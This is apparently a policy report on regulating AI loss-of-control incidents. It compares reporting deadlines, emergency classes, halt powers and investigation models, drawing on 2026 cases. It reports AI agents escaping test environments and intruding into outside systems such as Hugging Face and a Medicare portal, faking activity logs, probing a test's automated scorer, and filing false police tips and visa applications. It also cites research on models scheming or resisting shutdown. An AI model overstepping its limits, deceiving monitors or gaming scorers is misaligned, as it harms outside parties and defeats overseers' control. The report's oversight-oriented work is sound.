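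China's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical information infrastructure to report within one hour any incident rated "relatively major" or worse on the official scale. Most other network operators have four hours. Operators first report what they know, add to it later and submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so a Chinese company that found an intruding agent in its systems would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to.

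The Australian government accepted all the recommendations of its review of the Medicare case in November. They include mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and the government plans to introduce the legislation next year. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* adds that the rules would cover every frontier AI company operating in Australia and require "rapid" disclosure to a new regulator. The government has published the 18 recommendations but not the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

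### The US federal demand

The White House has demanded reports without creating a clear legal duty to make them. In early October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just set up, called reporting and repairing harm a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It did not specify how the government would check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, or what the penalties would be, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* (in Polish). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the task force as a group of advisers. Advisers can't create a legal duty, which requires a statute or a regulation made under one.

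The task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, cited Anthropic's visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national standards. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the dates companies agreed with the White House in early December concern internal teams, auditors and an oversight committee. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.

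In the meantime, the federal guidance of October 2026 offers a voluntary channel. Operators first make any legally required reports, and can then share information on control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Descriptions of what to share differ slightly. The NSA's press release (2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts", while Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reads the guidance as also covering incidents that affect nobody outside the developer. A developer that relied on the press release might therefore not report an AI system's escape if it caused no harm.

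### Deadlines compared

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
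| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Begins at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | EU still phasing in high-risk duties |
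| China | 1 hour or 4 hours, depending on the operator | In force, for cybersecurity incidents |
| US task force | "Immediately" | No clear legal force |
| Australia | Not yet set | Proposed |
| US nuclear, 10 CFR 50.72 | 1, 4 or 8 hours | For comparison |
| US nuclear, 10 CFR 50.73 | Written report within 60 days | For comparison |

In California, the 15-day report goes to Cal OES, but the 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police. Cal OES, the office responsible for AI incidents, could therefore be among the last to learn of an emergency.

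The Code allows less time for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, presumably because it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. Its five-day tier suits the 2026 cases best. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day report would have been due by 25 July.

### What the nuclear rules add

US nuclear rules separate a quick telephone call from a later written report. Under 10 CFR 50.72, a reactor operator must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours for events such as a shutdown that its licence conditions require, and eight for less urgent ones, such as a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it then has 60 days from discovering the event to send a written account of the causes, the safety consequences, the corrective actions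 and any similar earlier events. An executive order of May 2025 required the commission to revise its regulations, so anyone borrowing these deadlines should check the current text.

An AI regulator could also copy the four-hour trigger that requires a reactor operator to call if it plans a press release about a safety event or has notified another government agency. Under an AI version of this rule, Google would have had to tell the regulator about Gemini's hacks before it confirmed them to the *Wall Street Journal*.

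The deadlines in 10 CFR 50.72 are harder to copy. Most run from the event, not from its discovery, which is reasonable for a plant where staff watch the instruments day and night. AI operators often learn of an incident weeks later. A four-hour deadline from the event would have expired before anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

### Where the time went

Hoefer notes that the Philadelphia case involves at least three different time intervals. The useful ones for a regulator are from the event to its detection, from detection to the first report, and from that report to when the affected party can act on it.

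In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar puts this at 84 days after the breach, which implies that the breach occurred on 18 June. OpenAI has said it learned of the breach in August, so detection took between 44 and 74 days. Fischer and Presta write that the company then waited a month. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 10 August, detection took 53 days and notification another 31.

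Even then, OpenAI sent the notice to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta, rather than directly to the people who needed it. Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, took four days to investigate and report the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

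In the Philadelphia case, Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before detection.

TechRadar says that Google took about four months to confirm a May breach involving Gemini, while Fischer and Presta say that it waited nearly two months to tell the public. Both figures can be right if the first runs from the breach and the second from Google's discovery of it. Google would then have taken about two months to detect the breach, but this is an inference, since neither account dates the discovery. The accounts also don't establish when the three companies heard about the breach.

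| Case | Event to detection | Detection to first report | Report to affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | About 53 days | About 31 days | No delay on paper, but sent to a general inbox |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | A few days | None, since the police received the report directly |
| Gemini | Perhaps two months | Nearly two months, to the public | Unknown |

### Which deadlines would have helped

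Suppose each duty had applied and the clock had started at detection. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward from day 84 to day 56, and a 15-day deadline would have brought it forward to day 68. In the Gemini case, either deadline would have brought the notice forward by more than a month, if the inference above is right. For the Philadelphia tip, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 13 October, after the police knew, and a 72-hour deadline would have saved a few days at most.

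None of these deadlines shortens the time before detection, which was the longest part of the delay in two of the three cases. A strict deadline that runs from discovery could lengthen that time by discouraging operators from looking for incidents. The law therefore needs to require operators to look. It could require any operator that gives agents internet access in training, testing or internal use to screen the records within seven days after each run. The reporting deadline would then run from when the operator discovered the incident or when a reasonable screening would have revealed it, whichever came first.

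Under that rule, with 72 hours to report, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 28 June, 74 days earlier than it did. This assumes the screening would have caught it, which is plausible for a break-in but less so for the police tip, which looked like an ordinary form submission. Operators can screen very large numbers of runs, as Anthropic did, but even a careful search can miss an incident, so the law should require operators to search competently, not to find every incident.

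Reporting deadlines can depend on an incident's severity grade. The operator works out the deadline from its own provisional grade, choosing the higher grade if unsure, and the regulator can change the grade later.

| Provisional grade | First notice to the regulator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days |
| 2 | 72 hours |
| 3 | 24 hours |
| 4, or any incident in which an agent is still active in an outsider's systems | One hour, by telephone |

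OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident (grade 3) by 21 July, and AISI would have had to report the attempt to insert malicious code (grade 2) by 31 July. A reportable near miss would be due within 15 days unless the danger was continuing.

### Telling the people affected

Operators should have to tell affected parties about more incidents than they have to report to the regulator. The combined trigger would not require an individual report of the false police tip, but the police still need to know that the witness doesn't exist. An operator should notify any outsider it can identify whose systems, data or decisions its agent affected, even if the incident is grade 1.

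The federal guidance already recommends much of this. National Law Review's summary says that operators should notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' security staff. Australia plans to set a fixed period for notifying affected parties but hasn't decided its length, according to HeadTopics. Australia also expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

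Seventy-two hours from detection is a reasonable deadline for reporting, shortened to 24 if an agent may still have access or has taken passwords that still work. Companies often delete security logs after 90 days, according to TechRadar. Australia received its notice on day 84, six days before logs kept on that schedule would be deleted. A notice four months after the breach, as may have happened in the Gemini case, could arrive after the logs are gone.

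Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's did not meet those requirements. An operator should use the recipient's security contact and get an acknowledgement. If none arrives within a day, the regulator or the national cyber agency should take over finding a contact. Public bodies also need an internal procedure for passing these reports on.

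The notice should give the affected party what it needs to search its own systems:

- the dates and times of the activity, and the systems the agent reached;
- the internet addresses, account names and files that would appear in the logs;
- any data or passwords the agent took, and anything it left behind;
- whether the agent has stopped, and whom to call.

Individual notice is not always practical. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets, but only the company whose application it compromised needs individual notice. For the others, Anthropic could publish the addresses that the scan came from.

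### What each report should contain

California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could fill it in within an hour, but a regulator could not grade an incident from it. The European Commission's template is a better basis. It has nine fields (listed by act legal), and the first seven are due in the initial report. The table keeps those nine fields and gives suggested content for each stage.

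| Field in the Commission's template | First notice | Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Best estimate, and whether the incident is continuing | Corrected dates | Confirmed timeline |
| 2. Harm and victims | Known and suspected | Updated count | Full assessment, including the victims' own accounts |
| 3. Chain of events | The limit crossed and the systems reached | Sequence reconstructed so far | Complete sequence |
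| 4. Model involved | Name and version, or "unknown" | Any other models found | Configuration and active safeguards |
| 5. Available evidence | Which records exist and who holds them | Gaps discovered | Index of the evidence |
| 6. Response | Whether the operator has stopped the agent, and how | Work completed | Corrective measures and how the operator tested them |
| 7. Recommendation to authorities | Any urgent warning to others | Revised advice | Lasting advice |
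| 8. Root cause | "Uninstructed", "manipulated" or "unknown" | Working explanation | Full analysis, including inputs and failed safeguards |
| 9. Related patterns | Not required | Similar runs found | Similar incidents and near misses |

The visa applications show why the template has fields for both a start and an end date. Anthropic told the State Department that its model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News. If all 20 applications form one incident, it lasted well over a day, which makes it grade 2 on the severity scale.

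An AI regulator should add six fields to the template. One is the report's status (first, interim or final), which act legal points out is missing. The others are the names of the operator and any evaluator, when and how someone detected the incident, whether it involved internal use, which affected parties the operator has notified, and the operator's answers to the four severity questions. The regulator needs the detection date to check whether the operator met its deadline.

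The Code requires an interim report every four weeks until the incident is resolved. This is a sensible minimum, but an operator should also have to report within 24 hours if it discovers another victim or a fact that raises the incident's grade. California's optional amendments are too weak, because a developer could describe an incident as mild in its first report and never correct this after learning that it was serious.

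The Code's final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, so an operator that is slow to call an incident resolved can postpone the report. The nuclear rule avoids this by counting 60 days from discovery. That seems feasible for AI, since OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face incident in late August, less than six weeks after OpenAI identified its role. A regulator could grant extensions for harder cases and record the reasons.

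Several authorities may want the same facts. Participants in NIST's workshop asked for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov. Regulators could agree on one form even if their deadlines differ, so that an operator fills it in once and sends it to each authority by the relevant deadline.

### The risk of early mistakes

Early reports will contain errors, and some in the industry see this as a reason for longer deadlines. Slides from the May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against reporting timelines that "don't allow for thorough analysis". The slides appear to come from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which has an interest in longer deadlines. But the concern is reasonable. A mistaken report can lead an affected party to investigate the wrong system, and the engineers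 who write reports may also be trying to stop the agent.

The objection is strong against a rule that demands a full explanation within days. For example, a root-cause analysis due in the first week would have recorded Anthropic's early view of its July incidents, which the company later revised. The objection is much weaker if the first notice only has to describe what happened and the operator can answer "unknown". According to act legal, the Commission's template works this way, and providers must report what they know and record what is missing. The Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

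A first notice about the Hugging Face incident on 21 July might have established only that OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and probably entered another company's live systems. Later reports could have given the number of systems and agents involved. The first notice alone would still have given the regulator a reason to ask whether other tests were running under the same conditions.

The Medicare case shows how waiting for certainty can delay the response to an incident. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. During the month OpenAI waited, Australia could not check its own logs or look for other affected systems.

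Staged reporting requires the regulator to treat first notices as provisional. Operators should mark each answer as confirmed, estimated or unknown, and correct errors as soon as they find them. They should also be able to withdraw unfounded reports, as US reactor operators do when later analysis shows that an event did not need reporting. If the regulator publishes first notices as established fact or penalises honest errors in them, operators will delay reporting until their lawyers are sure of the full text.

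## Responding in the first hours and days

A first notice helps only if the recipient can act on it. During an incident, a government has to confirm that it is real, decide who leads, have the agents stopped or isolated, warn the people at risk, and escalate if the stop fails. Officials need to settle most of this before the first notice arrives.

### Confirming an incident and choosing a leader

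To confirm an incident, officials need to know only whether an agent is outside its limits and whether it is still active. They can investigate the reasons later. If the operator reports the incident, it can usually establish both facts from its own records within hours. If the victim reports it, the agent's operator may be unknown. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked its own agents to it on 20 July. If a regulator had been able to send the intruder's network addresses and the times of its activity to every frontier developer and large cloud host, and require an answer the same day, it might have saved most of those four days.

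An incident report also has to reach someone who can act on it. In May 2026 a security researcher found keys to cloud accounts of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter asked about it. CISA was better prepared than most organisations, since its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives civilian federal agencies standard procedures for cyber incidents. But it had no plan for a cloud or code-repository incident, and it lost more time writing one during the response.

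US policy has divided the lead on major cyber incidents since 2016, and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan builds on that division. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, pursues whoever is responsible, while the Department of Homeland Security, now mainly through CISA, helps the victims. This division doesn't cover the operator of a runaway agent, which is neither an attacker nor a victim. An AI plan could have the AI regulator deal with the operator, leave CISA to help the victims, and name one official to settle disagreements between the two agencies.

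That official also needs political protection. In Security Magazine, John Strand, who owns a security company, praises a new response plan but asks for clarity about who may order a network shutdown and what political protection that person has. Without it, an official who fears blame for a false alarm will wait for more evidence.

### The nuclear emergency classes

US nuclear plants settle these matters before they start operating. NRC's *Emergency Classification*, a page from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out four classes.

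| Class | Condition | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be degrading, or there is a security threat | Staff stand ready and handle information systematically |
| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially or could do so; any release of radioactive material should be minimal | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities receive current information |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Emergency centres open, monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation take up their posts |
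| General emergency | Serious core damage has occurred or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Protective measures for the public begin, as planned in advance |

Nuclear plant staff choose an emergency class by checking emergency action levels, which are observable conditions such as the pressure inside the containment building. NRC's *Appendix E to Part 50* requires the operator to agree on the initial levels with state and local governments, get the commission's approval, and review the levels with those governments every year. When a plant reaches a level, the emergency plan determines the response, which Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* calls a "graded response".

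Under the rule as it stood in August 2026, a reactor operator must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indication that the plant has exceeded an action level. It must not use those minutes to try to repair the plant and avoid declaring. It then has 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. If the danger is urgent, they should be able to alert the public within about another 15 minutes, or about 45 minutes after the first indication.

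Most emergency declarations at US nuclear plants are minor. In 2013, plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts, and nothing more serious, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. The figures are old, but they suggest that a regime can use its lowest classes routinely without causing alarm, and that doing so gives staff practice.

A government can copy the advance agreement, the ban on delay and the fixed actions from reactor emergency planning, but it can't rely on geography in the same way. Emergency planners know who lives within ten miles of a reactor, whereas the people at risk from an AI agent could be anywhere its connections reach, and the operator may have to work out where that is from logs.

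### A trigger-and-action table for AI

Responders use the following classes to decide what to do during an incident. The separate severity grade is a judgement of how serious the incident turned out to be.

| Class | Trigger | What the operator does | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | A control stops an agent that tried to pass a limit, or monitoring fails while agents are running | Pauses the affected agents until it understands the attempt or monitoring works again | Nothing beyond handling any ordinary report |
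| Alert | An agent has left its environment, used network access its operator meant to deny, or disabled or deceived its monitoring | Stops the agent, pauses similar ones and revokes their credentials; calls the regulator if it cannot confirm the stop within an hour | If called, a duty officer checks that the stop has worked |
| External emergency | An agent is active in an outside party's systems, or something it left there is still running | Takes all the steps above, calls the regulator within an hour, and warns the affected parties | Names a lead official, asks other developers and hosts to look for related activity, and orders a halt if the operator has not made one |
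| General emergency | Attempts to stop the agent have failed, or it is disrupting an essential service | Gives the authorities its records and its engineers' help | National emergency authorities take over, order hosts or networks to isolate the agent, warn the public and contact other governments |

The operator declares the highest incident class whose trigger has been met, within 30 minutes of the first sign of the incident. This is twice the limit for nuclear plants, because few AI operators have anything like a control room. Exercises should show whether 30 minutes is realistic. The operator never has to wait for the declaration before stopping the agent. An affected party can also call the regulator directly, since it may notice the agent before the operator does.

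AISI's tests would have counted as an alert on 28 July, when monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The institute ended all the runs within an hour, so it would not have needed to telephone anyone. OpenAI's incident would have counted as an alert on 8 July, when its agents reached the public internet, three days before they entered Hugging Face's live systems. Stopping them that day would have prevented the intrusion. But a table of triggers only helps an operator that notices the trigger, and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July.

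### The ten federal practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that covers much of the operator's side of incident response. National Law Review groups the guidance's ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare (practices 1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10).

1. Limit each agent's access to what its task requires, and be able to block or terminate it rapidly.
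2. Get people ready through drills, severity scoring, channels for outside reports and independent audits, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk.
3. Monitor agents for unexpected activity.
4. Test the monitors and keep agents from interfering with them.
5. Preserve and analyse evidence.
6. Stop undesired activity and limit its effects.
7. Verify that containment works before restarting.
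8. Coordinate with affected parties.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information with the public where appropriate.

Practices 5 and 6 matter most in the first hours. The operator should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. It should revoke any credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close any route by which the activity could resume. It should also check whether similar agents took part or whether the same control failed elsewhere. People should verify the key facts, and if the operator uses AI models in the analysis, some of them should come from a different model family. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should apply when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, even if no agent has visibly misbehaved.

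The 2026 cases support the duty to pause similar agents, because related runs tended to fail together. Revoking credentials matters because an agent can work through several tools and services at once. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said isolating one machine may therefore not stop an agent.

TechRadar also finds a gap in the guidance, which lists four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The article recommends giving every agent its own short-lived, revocable credential. A company could then cut off one agent and leave the rest of its systems running.

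ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices draw on established methods for handling cyber incidents and on the experience of NIST's AI centre in testing frontier models. Most of the practices are ordinary good engineering, but neither source is a test of them in a real loss of control. The larger limitation for a regulator is that all ten are for the operator, and they do not cover what a government should do if the operator is slow, does not answer, or wrongly believes that it has stopped its agents.

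### A framework for far worse incidents

In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND called for emergency protocols. Gruetzemacher goes further by matching types of incident to types of response, but only for catastrophes.

He first separates cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme losses, from cases in which they could not regain it. The recoverable cases need a response plan. No response would work in the unrecoverable cases, so governments can only change infrastructure in advance to make them recoverable. For example, large power stations could keep a physical shutdown mechanism that people control and software cannot override. Governments could also stockpile food and medicine so leaders would be less afraid to order a drastic shutdown.

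The response to a recoverable case has two steps. Containment restricts the data centres, networks or power that the AI system depends on. Neutralisation removes the threat, and has to happen before the authorities lift the restrictions, because otherwise the threat would be uncontained again.

How to contain an incident depends on its cause. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a reactor. If a breaker fails, the default should be disconnection. For adversarial cases, where an AI system is resisting control, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which progressively more senior officials authorise the steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

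The evidence for this is thin, as the paper is conceptual and contains no new data. It is motivated by experiments in which models schemed, deceived or resisted shutdown, and it borrows its methods from finance, power grids, nuclear safety and Cold War strategy. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between his classes are unclear and that the distinction between circuit breakers and escalation needs more work. He also leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, which a government would need first.

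The Hugging Face case shows how hard it would be to apply the accidental and adversarial labels. Hundreds of agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which looks accidental in his sense, but they also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks adversarial. Nobody could have chosen between the labels in the first hours. A regulator can avoid the choice by combining the two methods, so that the agents stop automatically, as with a circuit breaker, and stay stopped until somebody verifies that it is safe to resume.

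### Powers to order a halt

The power to order an operator to stop its agents matters when the operator refuses, cannot reach the agents itself, or disagrees that anything is wrong. No order is needed if the operator has already stopped them.

Of the regimes compared here, the EU's gives a regulator the strongest power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can fine a provider that does not comply, so the request works much like an order. But the power suits a dispute lasting months better than an emergency. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. Because the wording refers to the market, it also does not clearly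 cover a model that a company runs only internally, such as the research model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face.

Cal OES cannot order a halt in California, so the attorney general would have to ask a court for an injunction. Courts can act within days if necessary, but someone must first know about the incident and prove a case. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the intrusion.

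The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their leading models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the order bars agencies from using it to make such reviews mandatory. A review before release would also not stop a test already running. To stop one today, a federal agency would in practice have to ask the developer or persuade a court.

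A narrow emergency power would fill this gap without giving officials general control over AI development:

> The regulator may order an operator or host to suspend an AI agent, and related runs, if it reasonably believes that the agent is active in an outside party's systems without permission, or that the operator cannot confirm that it has stopped an agent that is operating outside its limits. The order must be the narrowest that would stop the activity. A named senior official signs it and gives written reasons within 24 hours. The order expires after 72 hours unless a court extends it. An operator or host that complies in good faith is not liable to its customers for the interruption.

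The main weakness of these powers is jurisdiction. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal, an Australian order could have bound OpenAI's business in Australia but might not have covered the computers running the agent. Governments with such powers should exchange the names of their duty officers and agree in advance to act on one another's urgent requests, at least for external and general emergencies.

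### Exercises and staff

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a fictional incident and decide what they would do at each stage. In 2024, CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents, with government and company staff. NIST plans more through a new community of specialists, according to MeriTalk. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, describe a short exercise, a 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system.

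An hour of discussion can reveal that two officials each expect the other to lead, or that nobody has the developer's night-time phone number, but it cannot show whether a stop command works. Operators should therefore also test their stop mechanisms on running agents in a safe environment, and the regulator should watch some of these tests.

The 2026 cases supply realistic scenarios:

- A company reports an intrusion on a Saturday night and does not know whose agents are responsible.
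- A foreign developer sends notice of a breach to a public inbox, and the agent may still have access.
- An operator says that it has stopped its agents, but a cloud host still sees activity.
- The regulator has to decide whether to suspend a model that hospitals are using.

Organisers of an exercise should record how long each decision takes and who could not be found, and should cut off participants' usual communication channels for part of it. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic, lost its public status page during an outage in November 2025. A contributor to Security Magazine writes that Cloudflare's response team at first misidentified the cause, partly because communication had broken down.

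Staffing may be harder to fix than planning. By May 2026 the federal centre that tests AI models had completed more than 40 evaluations, but a Georgetown University analyst said it lacked the staff and computing power of the large technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Emergency cover adds to the staff needed, because a week has 168 hours and one desk staffed around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, and probably six with holidays and illness. Since serious incidents should be rare, a small regulator would do better with an on-call rota of engineers, backed by the national cyber agency's existing night desk.

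### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm during a test does little harm, since AISI could repeat the runs it ended. But suspending a model that hospitals, banks and software companies use all day could do more damage than the agent would have done.

Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should impose a given level of containment only when the damage from the incident would roughly match the damage from the containment. In the first hours nobody knows how much damage an incident will do, so the comparison needs a probability. Stopping is worthwhile if

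p × D > C

where p is the probability that the agent will cause serious harm if it continues, D is the harm that a stop would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose an agent could do $100 million of damage. If pausing a test costs $100,000, the operator should pause it whenever the probability is above 0.1%. If suspending a public service costs $50 million, the probability has to be above 50%. Real estimates will be much rougher than these invented figures, and money is a poor measure of danger to life. But the comparison shows why one standard of proof cannot serve for both a test and a public service.

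Regulators can also reduce C. Cutting off an agent's access to the internet or to tools may be enough, and people can keep using the same model for ordinary questions. In the three best-documented cases of 2026, stopping the tests would have stopped the activity, and no public service had to close. Good monitoring also helps. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident extends may suspend far more systems than necessary.

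Some false alarms could be deliberate. A competitor or hostile government that knew the triggers might imitate an escaped agent to get a rival's service suspended. When an outsider complains, the regulator should therefore check the operator's records immediately, and suspend the service only if the records support the complaint or the operator cannot produce them.

### Agents that act faster than officials

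Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, and the 2026 cases support this warning. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed took place over about five days, an average of one every 25 seconds. The malicious package from Anthropic's tests was public for roughly an hour, and fifteen systems ran it. A regulator notified at the end of a one-hour deadline could not have prevented any of those systems from running it.

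This rules out any plan in which an agent keeps running until an official approves the stop. It doesn't affect the table above, in which the operator's own controls stop the agent and people classify the emergency afterwards. Nuclear reactors also shut down automatically, without waiting for approval. Officials handle the work that takes hours or days anyway, such as finding other victims, asking other developers to search their records, and overruling an operator that wants to continue.

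In 2026, slow detection caused far more delay than slow officials did, so for incidents like these a government gains more from better monitoring by operators than from shortening its own procedures by minutes. That would change if agents could do lasting damage within seconds, for example by moving money through a payment network. Officials could not respond in time then, and only limits built into the network beforehand would help.

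## Investigating the cause

Once the agents have stopped, someone has to find out why they acted as they did and why the safeguards failed. The operator usually starts the investigation, because it holds the records and wants to restart its tests. A regulator has to decide when the operator's account is enough and when an outsider should investigate. Civil aviation has had outside investigators with legal powers for decades, but the fullest outside investigation of an AI incident took place at the operator's invitation and on its terms.

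### How aviation investigates

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention makes the prevention of accidents and incidents the sole objective of an aviation investigation. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and countries must keep investigations separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, and it should release a final report within 12 months if possible.

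The rule against assigning blame lets investigators pursue causes that are nobody's fault, such as a confusing display, and gives witnesses less reason to keep quiet. But it also duplicates work, because victims still want to know who was responsible, and a court has to establish that separately, often from the same evidence.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. The board can therefore criticise the regulator's rules and inspections, but it can only recommend changes. The same separation would be useful for AI, because if a regulator had ignored an early report about agents on message boards, its own conduct would be one of the causes to examine.

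The NTSB also admits companies as parties to an investigation. A manufacturer or airline may supply technical staff who work under the board's direction, but it may not send lawyers or insurers. The board gains engineers who know the aircraft, and the company can fix a fault before the final report. But a company facing lawsuits also learns the evidence early and can steer attention away from its own product. To limit this, the board writes the analysis and the statement of probable cause itself. An investigator of AI incidents would need the developer's help even more, because nobody else knows how the developer trained the model. The investigator should also admit affected companies such as Hugging Face, which have their own records.

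49 U.S.C. § 1154(b) bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report as evidence in a suit for damages, although the investigators' factual reports are admissible. The board can therefore name a probable cause without in effect deciding the lawsuit. But victims have to pay their own experts to prove what the board may already have concluded. This would cost victims of AI incidents more, because there are few experts and the operator holds most of the evidence. An AI incident law that copies this bar should give affected parties the full factual record.

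Under Annex 13, the country where an air accident happens leads the investigation, which makes sense because the wreckage is there, and the countries of the operator and manufacturer send representatives. This rule fits AI badly because the evidence of an AI incident is mostly on the operator's computers, which may be in another country. In the Medicare case, this would favour an American lead with an Australian representative, if the United States had an investigator with the necessary powers.

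### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack, and the three organisations agreed terms on 29 July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between then and 16 August. They published their report ten days later. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

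OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, from which nearly all the records came. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, what they did and why. The scope excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned corrections.

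The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they wrote in their drafts that the evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

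OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Greenblatt and his METR colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

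### What the investigators concluded

The investigation changed the explanation of why the agents hacked Hugging Face. The law firm Faegre Drinker had said they did it "in pursuit of answers to a security test", but METR and Redwood found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

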